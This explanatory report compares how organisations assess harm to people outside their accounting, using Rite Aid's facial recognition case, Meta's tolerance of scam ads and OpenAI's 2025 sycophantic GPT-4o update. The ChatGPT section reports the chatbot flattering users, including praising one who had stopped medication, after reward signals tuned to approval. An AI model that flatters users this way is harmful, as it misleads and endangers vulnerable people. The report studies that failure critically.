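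The evidence that the software made more mistakes about some groups is less direct. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, as were alerts for enrolments with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC went further in its press release, describing false positives as more likely in Black and Asian communities. Nobody could measure the difference properly because Rite Aid had not tracked the software's errors.

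Because of one false match, Rite Aid staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave the store. The system had matched her to a photograph that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Because of another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work.

### What Rite Aid counted

Rite Aid used facial recognition to keep suspected thieves out. The internal documents the FTC quotes refer to enrolments and "hits", meaning matches. One presentation was in favour of expanding the programme after its pilot and listed just one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

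Rite Aid had little idea how often the software was wrong. It did not measure false positives during the pilot or ask either supplier for test results. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid had standards for the lighting, angle and expression in photographs, but staff regularly ignored them. The second supplier's software let employees mark an alert as a bad match, and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but nobody enforced it.

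Leaving out the shopper's loss can change where a company sets the alert threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that acting on a correct alert saves a store $50 in stolen goods, and acting on a false one costs it $8 in lost profit. The store gains if more than 8 ÷ (50 + 8), or about 14 per cent, of its alerts are correct. It could wrongly eject six people for every thief and still gain. If each false ejection also costs the shopper $250 in lost time, delayed medicine and distress, the combined loss is $258, and more than 258 ÷ (50 + 258), or about 84 per cent, of alerts would have to be correct. A store that counted the shopper's loss would raise its threshold and accept missing more thieves.

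### The unfairness test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices. The statutory test, which the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* quotes in a later case, has three conditions. The practice must do consumers substantial harm, or be likely to; they must have no reasonable way of avoiding that harm; and any benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it.

A false match could lead staff to send a shopper away without a prescription. The FTC counted lost access to medicine as an injury, along with humiliation, searches, damage to reputation and the risk of wrongful arrest. Shoppers could hardly have avoided these injuries, since Rite Aid did not tell customers about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them. The company's savings on stolen goods count as a benefit only if they reach shoppers, for instance through lower prices, or help competition.

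In a risk register, the same incident would therefore appear as a separate entry from the one about publicity:

| | Publicity risk | Harm to a shopper |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The press reports the programme and customers object | Staff eject or search someone after a false match |
| Who bears the loss | Rite Aid | The shopper |
| How to estimate likelihood | Chance of a news story | False alerts per year, times the share staff act on |
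| How to score severity | Lost sales and reputation | Missed medicine, distress, search or arrest |
| What lowers the score | Secrecy, or fewer errors | Fewer errors, or a check before staff act |

Secrecy makes the first entry look better while making the second worse, because shoppers can't avoid or challenge a system they don't know about.

Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, and the FTC alleges that it did so only after learning that press coverage was imminent. The publicity risk listed in a reputation-based register was a real danger to the company, but by 2020 the programme had been running for years, and shoppers had already complained to Rite Aid about false matches.

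The complaint is weakest on the third condition. It asserts in one sentence that the system's benefits don't outweigh the harm, and gives no estimate of the theft prevented. Rite Aid could have contested this at trial. It could also have pointed out that one of its alert instructions was to escort pharmacy patients to the pharmacy, which suggests that it had given some thought to access to medicine.

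### What the required assessments would expose

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also set conditions for any future use of biometric surveillance systems, which identify or track people by their physical features. The main condition is a written assessment of how inaccurate results could harm consumers. *Biased AI systems face the music*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the harms the assessment must cover at a minimum, including physical, financial and reputational injury, stigma and severe emotional distress. The company must carry out the assessment before using a system and, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, repeat it every year.

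The table sets the main steps beside the failures that each would probably have exposed.

| Step | What the FTC alleges happened | What the step would probably expose |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment of harm to consumers | One listed risk, about publicity | Innocent people ejected, searched or reported to the police |
| Accuracy tests before use and at least yearly | No tests before use | The rate of false alerts, and differences between groups |
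| Enforced standards for photographs | Standards that staff ignored | Blurry enrolments that match many faces |
| Yearly training, with a review of performance | One to two hours, rarely verified | Staff who exceed instructions or can't judge a match |
| Continuing monitoring | No outcome for two-thirds of alerts | Photographs such as the Bronx one |
| Notices to shoppers and a complaints process | A secret system | People wrongly placed on the watchlist |

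The test conditions must closely resemble those in the stores, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*. Software that does well on clear portraits can do badly on night-time footage. A Rite Aid employee had complained that many of the incidents the company wanted to capture happened at night, when its cameras' pictures were poorest.

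A yearly test would have been too slow to catch the Bronx photograph, which produced its 1,000 alerts in under three months. Rite Aid already had the data to find it without a specialist test, by sorting the alerts by enrolment and by distance from the enrolling store. Ongoing monitoring would have given someone a reason to look at that data.

In the assessment, the company must also examine whether errors disproportionately affect people based on race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, and consider who lives near the stores. It must also ask whether shoppers can avoid the system without losing access to services. Reports go to the board or senior executives. The FTC explained in its guidance for businesses that the company must shut the system down if it has reason to believe that errors are contributing to a risk of harm.

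### Rite Aid's response and later FTC policy

When it settled, Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and noted that it had ended before the FTC's investigation began. That timing is compatible with the FTC's claim that the company stopped because of the prospect of press coverage. The description of a pilot is harder to reconcile with eight years of use and hundreds of stores.

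Rite Aid paid no fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023), but it had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them. A register that recorded only financial penalties would have shown no loss from the case. The court approved the settlement on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings by then, and it closed its last 89 stores in the autumn of 2025 after filing for bankruptcy again (Bacon, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, 2025). The five-year ban was still in force, so the company never had to apply the assessment programme to facial recognition.

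The FTC has since become more reluctant to use the unfairness test against AI products. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, under which it must review past orders that burden AI innovation. The commissioners concluded that the FTC had not shown in its original complaint that the tool injured or was likely to injure consumers, and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

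The Rite Aid complaint is much stronger on injury because staff had already confronted shoppers, but it has a similar gap on benefits. The stricter reading matters most for a deployer assessing a system before launch, when it has only predicted harms to put in the register.

A second change affects how the FTC treats the unequal errors. In August 2026, the agency stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, including claims of "unfair discrimination", according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It also agreed to loosen obligations in earlier settlements involving car dealers, but not in Rite Aid's. Under the new policy, the FTC could still act for a shopper whom staff wrongly ejected, but it would not bring a case merely because this happened more often to Black shoppers.

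Alvaro Bedoya, the commissioner who called the Rite Aid order a baseline for algorithmic fairness programmes, was one of two Democratic commissioners President Trump fired in March 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire them in June 2026, as Berry reported. The agency was left with two Republican members.

### Who counts as a consumer

The FTC treated everyone who walked into the stores as a consumer. In a risk register, the employees who received alerts would be the system's users, and the shoppers would be third parties, although they were also Rite Aid's customers. In a 2010 data-security order against Rite Aid, the FTC defined "consumer" more broadly, including employees and job applicants to protect their personal information.

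The 2023 complaint defines a false positive as a case in which the software mistakes a shopper for someone on the watchlist. This definition leaves out shoppers who were wrongly put on the watchlist. If an employee wrongly accuses a man of theft and enrols his photograph, and the software correctly recognises him on his next visit, an accuracy test would count the alert as a success even though he is innocent. The order requires the company to notify people when it enrols them and to let them contest their enrolment, which offers the best chance of finding such cases.

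The UK's Consumer Duty covers a narrower group but requires more of firms in advance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, introduced it in July 2023. Firms must seek good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm, including harm they could reasonably have been expected to predict. They must also monitor customer outcomes, look for groups who do worse than others, and report to their board each year. The Duty would cover all 4,000 customers whose accounts the invented bank froze by mistake, including the 3,920 who never won redress.

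In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. Parliament's Treasury Committee found this too passive. In January 2026 it called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI.

The Duty generally protects prospective customers too, so it can cover someone a lender's model rejects. It mostly excludes large corporate clients. It also wouldn't cover shoppers at a British drugstore, because it applies only to financial services, or people who have no relationship with the firm. If the bank's filter freezes a tenant's account, the tenant is a retail customer, but the landlord who doesn't get the rent is not. If a fraudster tricks someone into sending money to an account at the bank, the victim may bank elsewhere and not be its customer. A firm could record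 every foreseeable harm to its customers and still have no entry for the landlord or the fraud victim.

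## Scam advertisements at Meta: fines weighed against revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and some of its advertisers are fraudsters. An automated system estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta uses that score to decide whom to ban. The score rates advertisers, who are Meta's paying customers. The people who see the ads use Facebook or Instagram, but they are third parties to the score. If Meta doesn't ban a fraudster, these users can lose their savings, and Meta still gets paid for the ad.

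In November and December 2025, the news agency Reuters published articles based on internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, lobbying and safety staff had written over the previous four years. The articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

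In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion that year, about 10 per cent of its revenue. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

### From a fraud score to a higher price

Advertisers compete for space on Meta's platforms in an auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems calculate the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95 per cent. A likely scammer below that threshold stays in the auction but has to pay more to win, an arrangement Meta calls "penalty bids". Meta introduced it to cut scammers' profits and the number of people who see their ads.

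Uren (2025) argues in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* that the higher price also gives Meta a reason to accept risky ads, since Meta collects the penalty. According to Stone, tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, Meta earned no more from penalty bids than it would have from charging suspects the normal price, but it still kept revenue it would have lost by banning them.

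Other rules were more lenient. Meta blocked a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after at least eight flags, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Meta also personalises ads by interest, so a person who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more.

### What the 95 per cent threshold implies

A threshold for banning people implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is better when

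p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than C ÷ H. At the threshold the two sides are equal. With a threshold of 95 per cent, C ÷ H = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the rule weighs a wrongful ban 19 times as heavily as a missed fraudster.

| Ban threshold | Weight of a wrongful ban against a missed fraudster | Honest advertisers per 1,000 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 500 |
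| 80% | 4 | 200 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 |
| 95% | 19 | 50 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 |

Suppose 1,000 advertisers each score 90 per cent and the scores are accurate, so 900 are fraudsters and 100 are honest. Under Meta's 95 per cent threshold, they would all stay. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a wrongful ban costs an honest business $5,000 in lost sales and each fraudster takes $2,000 from victims. Banning all 1,000 would cost the honest businesses $500,000 and save victims $1.8 million. On these figures, the right threshold would be 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 2,000), or about 71 per cent. A 95 per cent threshold would make sense only if each fraudster took about $263.

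Penalty bids complicate this result because suspects below the line paid more, which presumably kept some of their ads from running. The ratio of 19 therefore applies only to the extra harm that a ban would have prevented. If higher prices already stopped 40 per cent of a fraudster's harm, a ban would save victims a further $1,200 instead of $2,000, and the right threshold in the example would rise to about 81 per cent. A wrongful ban would then count about 11 times as much as the fraudster's full harm under Meta's rule.

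There are other reasons for a high threshold. A small business may depend on Facebook for most of its customers, and the score may overstate the likelihood of fraud. A banned fraudster can also open a new account, so a ban may prevent less harm than it seems to. Reuters does not report how Meta chose 95 per cent, and the company may never have worked out a ratio.

If Meta counts only its own money, banning an advertiser costs it the advertiser's payments, R, whether or not the advertiser is honest. Leaving a fraudster in place costs it F in fines, complaints and lost users. If p is the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, a ban saves Meta money only when p × F is greater than R. If a fraudster brings in $1,000 in revenue and $600 in eventual costs, a ban loses Meta $400 even when it is certain of the fraud.

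### From "low severity" to the top score

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad "user experience". Managers told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. A scam that impersonated a major brand could therefore get more attention than one that used an invented name, even if the second did more harm to its victims.

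In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these reports. The staff hoped to cut that to 75 per cent. In response to the broader criticism, Stone said Meta had since greatly expanded the staff working on scam ads, user reports of such ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

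The fall in reports is better evidence than Meta's count of removed ads, which doesn't show how many remained. But people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* makes a similar objection, and notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024. That comparison is weak because Google's count doesn't show how many scam ads remained either.

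By 2025 Meta had given its handling of scams the highest possible risk score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. By one estimate, possible European and British rules could cost the company up to $9.3 billion by making it liable for users' scam losses. The ratings from 2022 and 2025 may use different scales, but both were based largely on the consequences of scams for Meta. A ranking of risks to the company eventually gave a harm to other people the top score, but this came years after staff had recorded a surge in fraud.

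### The allowance for lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

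The allowance covered revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ads by mistake. Stopping a real fraudster therefore used up the allowance in the same way as wrongly banning an honest business, and the money this saved victims did not restore any of it.

Uren exaggerates the gap by comparing the $135 million with the $16 billion and concluding that Meta would still have a $16 billion problem. The first figure covers half a year and the second a full year. Also, when Meta removes an ad from an auction, another advertiser usually takes the space. If replacement ads recovered 90 per cent of the lost revenue, the allowance would cover the removal of $1.35 billion of bad ads in six months. Even on that generous assumption, this is only about a sixth of the roughly $8 billion Meta projected for half a year.

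Meta planned larger reductions, aiming to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that faster progress was possible. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent of the company's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team after input from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 per cent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

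In May 2025 a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a new wave of banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff had found $28 million in banned ads in one month and proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of that. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

One argument for stricter action on scam advertisements is commercial. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, said that advertising works less well for everyone when people don't trust it (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). A half-yearly limit on lost revenue gives managers little reason to consider the slower loss from declining trust.

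### Expected fines as a measure of harm

In November 2024 Meta staff calculated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or a public figure. They wrote that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Another document anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. At the rate staff calculated, Meta would earn $1 billion from these ads in less than eight weeks.

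According to the November document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Neither the expected fines nor the revenue measures what victims lost, but the revenue gives a rough minimum, because a fraudster who spends $100 on ads has to take more than $100 from victims to stay in business. If Meta's staff classified the ads correctly, victims probably lost more than $7 billion a year to this category alone. A register that used expected fines as its severity score would record $1 billion at most.

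The total could be far larger. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, and Lazarus links these scams to more than $50 billion in consumer losses. Uren points out that "involved" may sometimes mean only that a fraudster talked to the victim on WhatsApp, and that it would be unfair to blame Meta's advertising business for those cases.

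### Scaling a fine for the chance of escaping it

A company can use expected fines as a stand-in for harm only if the fines are large enough. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the standard economic result. If an act does harm h and the authorities penalise it with probability q, the fine should be h ÷ q. The expected fine is then q × (h ÷ q) = h, so a company that cares only about money will go ahead only if it gains more than others lose.

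Suppose a set of ads earns a platform $3 million and costs victims $10 million, and regulators penalise one such case in five. A $10 million fine matches the harm but has an expected cost of only $2 million, so the platform expects to gain $1 million by leaving the ads up. A $50 million fine has an expected cost of $10 million, so the platform does better to remove them. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to lawsuits, where extra damages can make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability.

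Leathern has proposed that platforms give up any money they earn from scam ads, an idea Uren supports. This would be simpler than measuring victims' losses, but it would deter less. With a one-in-five chance of paying, the platform in the example would still expect to keep $2.4 million of its $3 million. Even if regulators caught every case, they could miscalculate the gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1994) show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that a small underestimate of the gain can leave a very harmful act profitable. If a court put the platform's $3 million at $2.9 million, the platform would still profit from ads that cost victims $10 million.

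The formula treats the chance of a penalty as fixed, but Polinsky and Shavell find that when enforcement costs money, the best expected fine is somewhat below the harm. They also warn that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible.

A company may also be able to lower its chance of a penalty. Japanese regulators judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Meta staff identified the terms people used to find scams there, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. But the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of the ads that remained.

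### A fine large enough to matter

According to Meta staff, regulators in Taiwan threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser, which is close to the kind of penalty the formula recommends. Staff calculated that the fines for not complying would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers' identities.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported a 96 per cent fall in investment scam ads, though it had also taken other steps, including using its own AI system to scan ads. Meta paid about $590,000 in fines in Taiwan in 2025.

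When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often to people in other countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and added, "This would go for harm as well." A register covering only Taiwan would have recorded a success and left out the fact that some of the harm had moved abroad.

Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could lose Meta up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. The total, up to about $9.9 billion, is far more than the $1 billion in expected fines but close to the $9.3 billion that European and British liability rules might cost the company. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools, and that verified advertisers already brought in 70 per cent of revenue.

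### Lawsuits and regulation since the articles

A Reuters reporter bought test ads that promised a 10 per cent weekly return through agencies, including two from Meta's directory of approved partners. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. When Reuters put its findings to Meta, the company deleted the directory and began a review of the partner programme.

During the test, Meta's software also offered ten AI-generated versions of the ad, one of which began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" This is legally relevant because Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for material that other people supply, so plaintiffs have tried to show that Meta helped to make the ads. Three victims of cryptocurrency scams make that claim in a proposed class action (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). In a separate dispute, the Consumer Federation of America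 argues that Section 230 doesn't give Meta sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

Other Facebook users say that Meta broke its own terms of service. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta told a federal appeals court in a September filing that the terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content.

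Governments have sued too. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles, and Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. Santa Clara County in California sued on May 11, 2026, seeking restitution, damages and an order against unfair practices, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). On October 22 Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta used its data on account holders to help advertisers target vulnerable people. Restitution would make Meta bear part of victims' losses directly, raising its internalised share.

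Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms report each year on the risks they create. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had not properly assessed the "severity and probability" of scam ads. The Commission was concerned that users were exposed to severe financial losses. It found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports, and it wants measures such as advertiser verification and easier ways to report scams.

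Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It can still contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion, or 12 times the penalties it had anticipated. Between April 2024, when the Commission opened its investigation, and the preliminary finding, ads of higher legal risk would have earned Meta about $18 billion worldwide at the rate its staff calculated in 2024, though only part of that would have come from Europe.

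## ChatGPT in 2025: harm to users that release tests did not measure

Harm is harder to detect when the person affected enjoys the product. In April 2025 OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT, released an update that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it.

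### The checks before release

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

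Before launch, the new version went through several kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly" off |
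| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on people who try to misuse the model rather than on people who ask for an honest opinion and get flattery.

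OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this "was the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They also report that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the newspaper's sources are right, staff had identified the fault before launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

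OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd praise, and some replies were dangerous. When one user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). On Sunday night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours.

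OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from late March. It described that version as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was live for only about four days, so it can't explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

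### Why approval is a poor measure of interest

Even an assessment that gives great weight to users' opinions, as OpenAI's did, can miss harm to them, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply when they read it. The reply's effect may come weeks later, after they have quarrelled with a relative or stopped taking a drug. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

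Users can even approve of a chatbot more because of the replies that harm them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers modified to be less agreeable. People who received sycophantic replies felt more justified in their behaviour and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated those replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want its advice again.

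Usage has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show which came first, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company can't tell from high usage whether its users are doing well. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is surely true of most.

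Average approval can hide harm to the people at greatest risk. In an invented example, OpenAI gives the old version to 10,000 people and the new one to another 10,000, with 15 vulnerable people in each group, and approval rises from 60 to 63 per cent. If the new version harmed all 15 of its vulnerable users and they all switched from approval to disapproval, this would lower its average by only 0.15 percentage points. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about 0.7 points. If the 15 liked the flattery, their votes would raise the score.

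In 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether, and some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Their attachment doesn't prove harm, and some of them may have lost something that helped them. But their protests and daily use would not help OpenAI tell whether the product was comforting users or damaging them.

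A dependent user who comes back every day counts as a success for the company. The internalised share of this harm could therefore be negative, meaning the company gains business from the harm, at least until someone sues.

### The Preparedness Framework and the gap below it

OpenAI also had a formal method for assessing risk to society. It had published version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, ten days before the update was fully live. The framework deals with "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three Tracked Categories, in which OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities before release:

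- biological and chemical, such as helping a novice make a known weapon
- cybersecurity, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets
- AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research

A risk has to meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category. The harm from sycophantic replies to vulnerable users meets few of them clearly.

| Criterion | Harm from sycophancy |
|---|---|
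| Plausible path to severe harm | Clear for individuals, doubtful for thousands of deaths |
| Measurable | Yes; the rival company Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022 |
| Severe | Below the threshold, unless one adds up many separate cases |
| Net new, so impossible with older tools | Doubtful, since people could find flattery elsewhere |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually builds up over weeks, though a death is irreversible |

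The April update would almost certainly have escaped the framework's tests anyway, because they cover incremental updates only when a model's abilities increase unexpectedly.

OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and quoted the old top threshold, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have caught the April fault, though, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, while a sycophantic model confirms what they already believe.

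OpenAI argues that the high bar gives the worst risks enough attention and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That is reasonable if the other work does cover them. In April 2025, OpenAI tested for catastrophes, malicious use and bad answers about suicide and health, and it measured popularity, but it had no release test for flattery, emotional reliance or the encouragement of delusions.

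OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from a single incident. Deaths that followed separate conversations would not obviously count together toward that threshold.

### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates how many people were affected.

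To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, checked its definitions with outside clinicians and looked for those signs in real conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the data as a statistical sample. Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people by multiplying them by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
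|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total lies somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially. When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a detector flags 70 in every 100,000 users, or 0.07 per cent, as showing signs of psychosis or mania. If 30 of those 70 are flagged wrongly and the detector misses 10 real cases, the true rate is 50 in 100,000, or 400,000 people in total. If only 10 are flagged wrongly but the detector misses 60 real cases, the true rate is 120 in 100,000, or 960,000 people.

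The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal without it, and some may have got help from it. In 2024, 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, according to figures Platformer cites. But mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking. That range is for people who might be vulnerable, so it is consistent with a much smaller share showing visible signs in a given week.

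OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 from August 15 with an update from October 3. An automated grader scored replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, reviewing more than 1,800 replies in all.

| Subject | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
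|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

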